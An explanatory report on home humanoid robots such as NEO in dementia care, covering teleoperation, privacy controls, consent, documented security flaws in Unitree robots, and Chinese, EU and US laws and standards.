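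These rates are invented to show how the numbers interact. We found no false-alarm rate or response time for a humanoid in an older person's home. To decide whether to rely on the alerts, a family would need both figures, measured over weeks of ordinary life, with the television on and John sitting down heavily in his chair.

### Steering a robot from another room

Once Brian understands that John is in trouble, he may want to act through the robot. *Teleoperation of Collaborative Robot for Remote Dementia Care in Home Environments* (Lv, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attempt to let caregivers do this. The caregiver wears motion sensors on the upper body, and YuMi, a two-armed robot made by ABB, copies the movements of the caregiver's hand.

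In the main test, an operator traced a horizontal line, a vertical line, a triangle and an arc, five times each at every setting. At the best setting, the robot's path differed from the operator's by 1.05 millimetres on average. However, the measure stretches the two paths in time to match each other before comparing them, so a robot that copied a movement perfectly but three seconds late would still score well.

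Delay matters more than millimetre accuracy when a person is reaching for the same cup as the robot. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the video arrived late but give no figure for the delay, which they judge tolerable as long as the caregiver works slowly. The control method added its own delay because the software planned each movement from roughly the last second of the operator's movements. With the published settings, a change of direction would take about 1.2 seconds to reach the arm, which moved at 13.5 centimetres per second. The arm would travel another 16 centimetres before responding, and further once the video delay was added.

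The researchers then demonstrated two tasks. In the first, the operator stood beside the robot and had it pick up a medicine bottle. In the second, a caregiver in another room used a web camera to guide the robot as it picked up a cup and passed it to an older woman, who took it easily. Lv and colleagues report no success rate for either task. The demonstrations show that remote handling was possible in 2020 with a seated person and a robot that did not have to balance on legs.

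Delay matters more when a robot is walking. NEO walks at 1.4 metres per second, so it would travel 70 centimetres if the operator's command took effect half a second after the picture left its camera. An operator can choose where the robot goes, but its own sensors have to stop it when John steps out of the bathroom.

### Who may operate NEO

1X calls its remote operators Experts, and owners schedule them for chores that NEO hasn't learned. The Experts are 1X employees in the United States, according to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025).

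The Jerusalem Post reports that nobody can take control of the robot without the homeowner's approval, and that the owner uses an app to decide when an operator may do so and for which tasks. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted in the same article that operators would do most of the work at first. OODA Loop adds that 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous. A family therefore cannot tell in advance how often a stranger would look into the house.

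Scheduled sessions are of little use in an emergency, and 1X's product page does not mention operators on call. Brian could connect to NEO himself, though. According to the page, owners can communicate and monitor remotely, and can pilot NEO from anywhere with the app and a virtual-reality device. He could walk the robot into the hall, look at John and talk to him. 1X promises that NEO will open doors for guests from the first day, so it might let the neighbour in, which could save more time than anything else it did.

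The robot should not try to lift John. Børnich said in an interview quoted by Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* that NEO cannot pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. Even a stronger robot could worsen a fracture by pulling an injured person upright. NEO's limits also rule out moving a hot pan off the cooker.

### Off-limits rooms, blurred people and recordings

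1X offers two main privacy controls. Owners can mark "no-go" zones, which the robot will never enter, according to *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025). They can also have people blurred. Oitzman describes blurred faces, while Unpublished and The Jerusalem Post describe blurring that hides people from the operator. The difference matters if John walks out of the shower, because blurring only his face would leave his body visible to the operator.

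Both controls can hinder help in an emergency. If the bathroom is off limits and John falls there, neither Brian nor an operator can send the robot in. If the software hides people completely, an operator may not see that the shape on the hall floor is John. The household could agree on an exception for emergencies, but then each false alarm would also open the bathroom to the robot and remove the blur, which at one false alarm a week would happen 52 times a year.

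An off-limits zone also depends on the robot's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is half a metre off, the robot may cross the boundary without detecting it. Even from outside the zone, its camera can see through an open door, so closing the door protects John better than only marking the room off-limits on the robot's map.

It is less clear what 1X records than what its operators can see. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes the company's FAQ, which says that 1X uses data from real tasks to improve NEO, does not sell the data or build a profile of the user, and lets owners opt out. But Børnich told The Wall Street Journal, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." He described accepting this as a "social contract" for people who buy the robot in 2026. It is unconfirmed whether owners who opt out can still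 use operators for every chore.

The two statements would be easier to reconcile if a detailed policy covered the robot. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), last updated the day before orders opened, covers the website, accounts and payments. It does not mention video or sound from the robot or recordings of operator sessions, and it sets no fixed period for keeping data. The pre-order terms refer buyers to this policy and to separate terms of sale, which may fill the gaps but are shown only at the time of purchase.

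Some other robots have more specific privacy notices. The *Spot Privacy Notice*, which covers Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, states that the company deletes customers' cloud data within ten days of deactivating their account. It also specifies which data owners can inspect and which stay encrypted until a technician examines them. Spot is not a home robot, but a family considering NEO could reasonably ask for the same information.

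Deleting the pictures has limited effect once a company has trained an AI model on them. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer interviewed by TechRadar, called the effect of that training "virtually impossible to completely unwind". She also warned that data people believe to be private may be obtained through a subpoena or search warrant, or by an intruder. John should therefore decide before the first session whether to allow training, while refusing can still keep his bedroom out of the model.

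### When the owner is not the person at home

The pre-order terms define "you" as the individual who places the order. In John's house, that would probably be Brian. He would have the app, approve the operator and choose the off-limits rooms, though John would be the one at home on camera. The terms do not mention other residents. They also limit the robot to the buyer's "personal, domestic use", so it is unclear whether a daughter may buy one for a mother who lives elsewhere.

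Brian authorises the connection by tapping a screen, but that does not mean John agrees to it. If John has MCI and can understand what an operator session involves, the decision should be his, and Brian should only carry it out in the app. Because sessions are scheduled, Brian can ask John that morning, "Someone from the company will steer the robot at eleven to do the washing. Is that all right?" If John says no, Brian can cancel the session or move it to a time when John is out.

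Consent is harder when John agrees at nine and has forgotten by eleven. NEO's ear rings change colour while an operator is active, but they also indicate the battery level and whether the robot is paying attention. John would have to notice the colour and remember what it means. He might do better with an operator who gives a name, explains the task and asks before starting. A stranger's voice from a machine could still frighten him, so Brian should be in the room for the first few sessions. *What The Rise Of Home Humanoid Robots Means For Privacy* (Sandoval, 2026) also discusses the human operators behind these machines.

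John needs a way to end the session that doesn't go through Brian's phone. The published descriptions give control to the owner and do not mention a veto for anyone else in the house. A spoken "stop", or a cover he can put over the cameras, would give him one. Operators should treat either as final for that day, even if the laundry is unfinished.

The same applies to Brian when he connects. A relative who can connect at any time may look in far more often than a company employee with an appointment. It is also unconfirmed whether the ear rings change colour when a relative connects. John and Brian could agree that Brian will phone first and use the cameras only if John doesn't answer.

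None of these controls has a track record in customers' homes yet, although heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that Neo is in production at a factory in Hayward, California.

### Leaks and security flaws

Approval in an app is a weak safeguard if someone can bypass it. Børnich has acknowledged that a breach is always possible, although 1X says it has built in several layers of protection. Other companies' robots have already had serious failures. According to a Fortune headline (2025), one man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums, which is worrying because he wasn't trying to break in.

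The best-documented security cases involve Unitree, the Chinese maker of the G1. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (April 2025) reported that two security researchers had found an apparent backdoor, preinstalled on the company's Go1 robot dogs, that let outsiders watch customers anywhere in the world. A public register of software flaws rated it critical and advised owners to disable the affected service.

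In September 2025, researchers disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids. An attacker could control the robots and steal data, and an infected robot could infect others, according to the OECD's *Unitree Robot Bluetooth Flaw Exposes Thousands to Remote Takeover* (2025). If every flat in a retirement housing block had the same robot, one careless household could put the whole building at risk, and a monitoring centre could lose its view of many residents at once.

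Victor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot-security company Alias Robotics, separately alleged that Unitree's robots send data to servers in China, Red Hot Cyber reports. The data may include sound, video and information about the robots' surroundings. If so, an owner could lose privacy through the robot's normal operation, even without an intruder.

Unitree was slow to respond. The researchers first contacted the company in May 2025 and published their findings because it reportedly stopped answering in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). By then, owners had been exposed for at least four months.

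In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) described two more flaws in a version of the G1. The Hacker News could not confirm that any software release fixed them, so owners had no version number to check their robots against. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) reports that the United States had by then put Unitree on a national security list. It also reports that 74 per cent of the company's humanoid sales in 2025 went to universities, research institutions and individual developers. Few of these robots are therefore likely to be in older people's homes.

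No published evidence shows that NEO has the same flaws, but the Unitree cases show what an intruder could gain from a robot with cameras and limbs. In John's house, an intruder could watch him, move the robot, or block its alerts while it kept sending Brian its regular "all is well" messages. That is another reason to give John an alarm that works without the robot.

In IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to turn Bluetooth off. A separate home network with its own internet access would keep an infected robot away from Brian's computer but still let it send alerts. Cutting the robot off from the internet would protect better against intruders, but then it could not call anyone if John fell.

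Software updates close security holes, but they can also restart the robot, change how it behaves or reset a privacy setting. Brian should install them when he is at home, then check that the bathroom is still off limits and send a test alert before he next goes out.

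## What laws and standards require

No law requires Brian to send that test alert or anyone to answer a real one. China, the European Union and the United States all have laws that cover some of what a robot does in John's house, but lawmakers wrote most of them for other products. Of the three, only China is preparing binding rules specifically for humanoids, and it has barely started.

### China's planned ethics standard

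On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry listed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots that it wants to write. In its notice, 工业和信息化部's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), the ministry invites comments only on this plan, from 3 to 9 December, although some press reports describe the ethics standard as a draft. AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), from a news aggregator, gives each standard 18 months for drafting. If work began in January 2027, the texts would be ready around mid-2028.

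China is planning an ethics standard for humanoid robots in response to their spread into home companionship, elderly care, childcare and public services, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). The standard would require informed consent for data collection, automatic protection in private settings, encrypted storage of biometric data and deletion within set time limits. The robot would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot while it is switched on. It would also need a single control that turns off its emotional mode, and its design could not encourage emotional dependence.

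*China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists the other eight standards, which would cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and management of the whole machine. The mechanical safety standard may matter most for John because it could set limits on falls and grip, but its contents are unconfirmed.

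Some of the ethics rules would be awkward in John's house. Automatic protection in private settings would presumably keep the robot's cameras off in the bathroom, and the published summaries mention no exception for emergencies. Users would also have to confirm intimate physical contact in advance. Modern Robotics' *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026) found no detailed definition of such contact. If it includes taking someone by the arm, a robot would have to ask John before steadying him as he lost his balance.

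It is also unclear who would control the emotional mode. If Brian turned off the robot's friendly manner from his phone, John might miss that manner much as people missed RoBoHoN when it was gone, even though his own robot would still be in the hall.

Modern Robotics adds, citing other press reports, that basic safety and care functions should not be behind a paywall. This rule would be useful for any robot with a monthly subscription, because a family that stopped paying could otherwise lose its fall alerts.

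Unitree, UBTech and AgiBot, three of China's largest humanoid makers, are helping to draft the standard. They know what their robots can do, but they would also benefit from rules that are cheap to meet, and Unitree was slow to deal with the security flaws in its robots.

### Guidelines and voluntary standards in China

Two days before the ethics plan, China's science ministry issued guidelines on the research and development of intelligent robots. According to *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引* (2026), they are for researchers' reference, so makers are not legally required to follow them.

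China's ethics guidelines for robot development are the most detailed official guidance on whether a human must be able to stop the robot. Xinhua's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026) reports that people should be able to pause, adjust or end a robot's operation, and that highly autonomous robots should have a dedicated supervision mechanism with set points at which a human confirms the next step. Under the guidelines, developers of robots for older people should carry out a special risk assessment. If the robot offers long-term companionship, they should also provide a way to end the relationship and should not try to increase users' attachment or hours of use.

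Li Tao of Nankai University, interviewed in Science and Technology Daily's *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (2026), describes supervision as a practical ability to understand, judge and intervene. By that definition, a button on the robot does not make John its supervisor if he has forgotten what the button does. The guidelines also call for a new risk assessment after a major update or a change of setting. Moving a robot from an office to the home of someone with dementia would surely count, but the guidelines are for developers, and the family may be the ones who move the robot.

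Under a June 2026 standard, every humanoid is to have a permanent 29-character code, and makers are to register all humanoids sold or used in China, according to Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (2026). After replacing a key part, a repairer must relink the code to the robot and retest the robot. By early June, the registration platform held about 28,000 robots from more than 100 companies. The standard is strictly worded, but its legal force is unclear; officials promoted it by signing agreements with cities and more than 30 leading companies.

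Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee behind that standard, explained that without reliable, real-time data it is hard to tell whether an accident came from misuse or a defect. However, the planned ethics standard would require robots to delete data within set time limits. If John were hurt on Monday and Brian learned of it only on Friday, a short limit could erase the evidence. The standards on data recording and ethics will need to set consistent limits for how long a robot keeps its records after a fall or collision.

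China has also published six national standards on what humanoids should be able to do. They take effect on 1 April 2027, but they are recommended rather than mandatory, as RFID World's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026) notes. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives some of the figures:

| Ability | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Speed near people | No more than 0.5 m/s |
| Highest stable walking speed on flat ground, unloaded | At least 1 m/s |
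| Picking up rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% success |
| Picking up soft or fragile objects | At least 85% success |
| Moving heavy objects | 15 kg or more |

The speed limit is a suggestion within a voluntary standard, although Beijing Daily calls it a safety red line. It would help in a collision but not in a fall. A 30-kilogram robot has 3.75 joules of kinetic energy at 0.5 metres per second and about 29 joules at 1.4 metres per second, NEO's walking speed.

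The success rates are minimum levels for comparing robots and would be low for care. If a robot tried to fetch John a glass of water three times a day and succeeded 85 per cent of the time, it would fail about 13 or 14 times a month. Sometimes the glass would stay safely on the shelf, but other times it would break on the floor.

In August 2026 the industry ministry proposed completing at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (2026). Sales are moving faster than the standards. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports that UBTech had taken more than 13,361 orders for a new line of companionship humanoids, with deliveries due to start in September. Two of the line's three models are aimed at households and individuals. At the time, the only rules written for such robots were in a voluntary industry initiative.

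General laws already protect Chinese households to some extent. The privacy law requires separate consent for sensitive information such as health data and face scans. Under the Civil Code, someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the maker or the seller. But the injured person has to show that the robot was defective, which is the problem Xie described.

### China's trials with older people

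In June 2025, China's industry and civil affairs ministries invited robot makers and care providers to join a pilot programme for eldercare robots, due to run until 2027. According to press reports at the time, household projects had to cover at least 200 homes for at least six months. The exact terms are unconfirmed, and no results have been found.

A trial of that size could be far more informative than anything researchers have published so far. Two hundred homes for 26 weeks is 5,200 home-weeks. With no serious incidents in that time, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate would be

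3 / 5,200 × 52 = 0.03 per home per year

or one incident in about 33 years, compared with MoveCare's limit of 1.2 a year. That would require the makers to count incidents carefully and publish them, and the robots to move about while the older person was alone.

China's latest care plan, published on 23 November 2026, encourages companies to develop service robots for elderly care and supports their use in care institutions and communities. It sets no technical requirements and favours no type of robot. 程 (2026), in *不追人形网红，养老机器人要走务实路线*, welcomes this and argues that single-purpose machines are a better choice than humanoids for now, because they fail in more predictable ways and are easier to repair. A humanoid has to walk, grip, talk and balance at once, and a failure beside an older person is an accident.

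Makers also expect robots to enter institutions before homes. Gu Jie, the chief executive of Fourier, said the two big obstacles to putting robots in homes are very demanding safety certification and the robots' limited ability to cope in an unfamiliar room (郭 and 周, 2026, *机器人在WAIC扎堆“干活”，距离入户养老还有多远*). Gu did not name the certification, and China does not yet have mandatory standards for humanoids.

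Companies already offer simpler robots for homes. In *从试点到进家还有多远？* (2026), a Yangtze Evening News reporter lay down on the floor of a company in Nanjing, and four seconds later its robot announced that it had sent a warning to the family. Detecting a reporter who lies down in front of the robot is an easy case. The home version also lets relatives look through the robot's cameras remotely.

### The European Union's new machinery rules

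The EU has no law specifically for humanoids, but several general ones apply, and some of their dates fall within weeks of each other.

| EU law | Status in early December 2026 | Relevance to a home robot |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | In force since 2018 | Companies that store pictures of John |
| Medical Device Regulation | In force since 2021 | Robots whose makers give them a medical purpose |
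| Product Liability Directive | Covers products first sold after 9 December 2026 | Compensation for injury |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Falls, collisions, stopping and supervision |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, other duties from 11 December 2027 | Security flaws and updates |
| AI Act | In force, with some duties still to come | AI that performs safety functions |

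1X plans to sell NEO outside the United States from 2027, so the first robots it delivers in Europe will probably come under the new machinery and liability rules. The Machinery Regulation replaces an older machinery directive. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) stresses that recent changes to the AI Act's timetable do not delay the regulation.

For most machines, the maker assesses the risks, prepares a technical file and applies the CE mark itself, and no authority tests them first. The law requires an outside body to check certain categories, including safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". This requirement would seem to cover a robot whose software learned in a resident's home how close it could safely stand to them. A maker could argue that it does not cover a model that stays the same between updates.

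The regulation also may not cover every home humanoid. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's radio or low-voltage law covers them, and it is unclear whether a 30-kilogram robot that does laundry counts as such an appliance. European authorities accepted the 2014 safety standard for personal care robots as a way to meet the old machinery rules, which suggests that they see such robots as machinery.

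If the regulation applies, it comes closer than any other law to requiring someone to watch the robot. Machinery generally needs an emergency stop that works quickly without creating new risks. This is hard to achieve in a walking robot, which may collapse when it loses power. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must also let a remote supervisor follow its movements, receive warnings of danger and stop it, and the machine must not operate while this function is off.

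These supervision rules require the maker to build the supervision function, but do not clearly require anyone to use it. They suit a tractor in a field, where a farmer is paid to watch the screen. In John's house, the robot could provide a perfect view and a working stop command, but Brian could not use either while his phone was in a locker.

### European rules on AI, security and data

The AI Act may add further requirements. It treats AI that performs a safety function in a product as high-risk if the product needs an outside check under laws such as the machinery rules. Makers of high-risk systems have to keep logs, report serious incidents, and provide for human oversight, including a way to stop the system safely. These duties were originally due to apply to products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to a year, and it is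 unconfirmed which date and duties now apply to home robots.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that exploits someone's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A robot that kept pressing a confused man until he bought an expensive upgrade might break this rule, but one that gave him wrong information about his keys by mistake would not.

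Since September, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. That requirement would not have covered the first months of the Unitree case, because researchers reported the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. From December 2027, makers must also fix flaws without delay and normally provide security updates for at least five years.

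EU data-protection law applies to a company that stores or views pictures from John's house. Health information has extra protection, which might extend to a record of how often John asks for his keys. The law does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so it probably gives John no protection against Brian watching him through the app, though the company that runs the app still has to comply. This exception would not cover a paid care worker using the same app, because watching John would be part of a job.

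Whether medical-device law applies to a robot depends on what its maker claims it is for. A humanoid sold for housework is not a medical device, even in the home of someone with dementia. If the maker promoted the same robot for monitoring the progress of dementia, it would probably count as one, and an independent body would usually have to assess it before sale. A cautious maker may therefore avoid medical claims, which keeps its robot out of the system with the strictest checks.

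### Who pays in Europe

The new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim for harm from complicated products. It treats software as a product and holds makers responsible for faults in updates they control. Someone who suffers an injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, must prove a defect, the damage and the link between the two, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove.

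Much would still depend on the facts of the accident. If a robot fell on John while crossing an empty floor in his house, that would be an obvious malfunction, and he would have a strong case.

Suppose instead that the robot told John his walking stick was in the bedroom when it was in the hall, and he fell on the way to the bedroom. A robot that gives the right location 95 per cent of the time may be as accurate as people can reasonably expect, so the wrong answer might not count as a defect. John would also have to show that the robot sent him to the bedroom, which he may not remember. The robot's log could prove this if the company had kept it.

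In the third accident, John trips over a rug and the robot does not detect the fall. 1X does not advertise fall detection for NEO, so he could hardly claim that the robot lacked a promised feature. The result might be different if the company had sold it specifically for people living with dementia, because courts have to consider the needs of a product's intended users.

### The United States and foreign-made robots

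In July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, added foreign-made advanced robots to its list of technologies that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. New models of these robots cannot get the authorisation they generally need for import or sale, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026).

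The rule covers connected ground robots that weigh more than 1.9 kilograms, have cameras or similar sensors and use navigation software. Officials worry that foreign actors could use these robots to watch people or collect sensitive data, or could interfere with the robots remotely. The flaws in Unitree's robots show that the concern is reasonable, but the country of manufacture is a rough guide to security because an American robot could have the same kind of flaw.

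NEO weighs 30 kilograms, far above the weight threshold. 1X makes it in California, but a robot counts as American-made only if domestic components account for at least 65 per cent of its total component cost. The FCC plans to raise that share to 75 per cent in 2029. It is unconfirmed whether NEO meets the requirement or 1X needs an exemption. RoBoHoN weighs 400 grams, so it would fall outside the rule.

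Of 14 robot companies that the Boston organisation MassRobotics surveyed in August, 43 per cent expected the measure to help them and 43 per cent expected it to harm them, largely depending on where they made their products. A family cannot judge a robot's safety from its FCC authorisation, because the FCC does not test for dangers such as whether the robot could fall on someone.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission has authority over ordinary household products. It does not approve them before sale, but it can seek a recall. A company must report to the commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard. An incident that the older person forgets and the caregiver never hears about would not trigger a report, because the company would not have the information.

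The Food and Drug Administration regulates the robot if it is a medical device, which depends mainly on its intended use, as in Europe. A robot sold to fold laundry does not become a medical device just because it is used in an older person's home. Makers of higher-risk devices need clearance or approval before selling them.

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to Europe's. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads people about their data, and some states have stricter rules, especially on biometric information. For many households, the company's privacy policy will matter most. Injury claims usually fall under state law, and the result may depend on whether a court finds a defective design, an inadequate warning or careless use.

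Peggy Johnson, the chief executive of Agility Robotics, has urged American policymakers to rely on voluntary, industry-led standards instead of binding rules. Her company makes humanoids and would have to comply with any such rules. Voluntary standards can change faster than laws, which is useful while the technology is developing quickly, but they protect people only if the robot's maker chooses to follow them.

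### Standards for robots that balance

A standard can specify how to test a robot and what counts as a good result. European law allows makers to prove safety in other ways, but this is harder when no agreed test exists. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) develops many of the technical standards that makers use worldwide. Le Fil Robotique reports that, according to a guide for *Robot Magazine*, five planned ISO texts on humanoids and legged robots were all still unpublished in September 2026.

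ISO 13482 is the standard that most closely fits a humanoid robot left in an older person's home. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including ones that move around and fetch things. It requires makers to consider unstable robots, unexpected movements and differences in users' knowledge and physical condition. The risk assessment must therefore include frail users, but the standard gives no tested limit for how hard a robot may fall on them. A new edition was at the final approval stage in September. It is unconfirmed whether ISO has since published it or what it requires of robots that must balance to stay upright.

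ISO 25785-1 addresses balance in mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that have to keep adjusting themselves to stay upright. However, it covers only industrial robots, and no publication date was found. A factory can train workers and mark out areas where they must not walk, but an older person at home may not have read the robot's instructions.

The International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 63310 in 2025, and China led its development. The standard sets performance criteria for robots that help people live independently in connected homes. It can help compare how well robots do this, but it does not set safety limits for walking robots that may fall. A family that sees "IEC 63310" on a box should ask which functions the maker tested and with whom.

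Le Fil Robotique points out that the same humanoid may need to meet different standards on a production line and as a service robot, so certification for factory use may not cover its use in an older person's home.

### Duties nobody clearly holds

| Question | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must anyone approve the robot before sale? | No known approval of the whole humanoid yet, mandatory standards planned | Usually the maker certifies it, with outside checks for some functions | Radio authorisation, and medical review for some devices |
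| Must a human be able to stop or supervise it? | Recommended in guidelines | Stop and supervision functions in machinery law from January 2027 | No specific federal rule for home humanoids |
| Who may see the data? | Separate consent for sensitive data, stricter rules planned | Companies need a legal basis, private household use is exempt | Mostly company policies and state law |
| Must anyone report incidents? | Makers must report serious product dangers | Makers must report serious accidents and exploited security flaws | Makers must report substantial hazards within 24 hours |
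| Who pays for harm? | Maker or seller of a defective product | Maker of a defective product, with easier proof from 9 December 2026 | Depends on state law |

The law gives most of the duties to the robot's maker, but Brian makes many of the important decisions in John's house. It isn't clear that anyone has to assess whether John can safely be alone with the robot. A doctor who assesses John's memory might not know about the robot, and the maker might test the robot's balance without knowing about John. The pre-sale rules do not require anyone to combine the two assessments.

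The duty to answer an alert is just as unclear. A caregiver who misses a call because he is in a meeting has probably not broken any rule on robots. Whether he has neglected the older person is a question for family or care law, and the answer may depend on how ill the person is and what the caregiver knew about the system. A monitoring company would have a clearer duty if its contract promised to answer within a set time, such as two minutes. Families can check whether the contract includes such a promise and what happens if the company breaks it.

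Laws on consent do not settle who should ask John again once he has forgotten agreeing. A company may have to show that it had permission to collect his data, but it is unlikely to know when he no longer understands why the robot is there. Brian is more likely to notice, but data-protection law probably does not bind him as a relative. If John has lost the capacity to make that decision, the law on who may decide for him varies by country.

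Someone should also check the robot in the home after a software update. The maker may have to reassess the general risks, but it cannot tell that a resident has bought a thick rug. In China, a repairer is supposed to retest a robot after replacing a key part, but no comparable rule clearly requires anyone to test it in the home after a software update.

Near misses are the most likely to go unreported. If the robot catches its foot on that rug and recovers half a metre from John's chair, nobody is hurt and John may not mention it. The reporting laws mostly cover serious harm or known defects, and they apply to companies, so Brian has no legal duty to report the stumble even if he finds out. A maker could collect data on near misses automatically, but only by recording more of what happens in John's house, which he may have refused.
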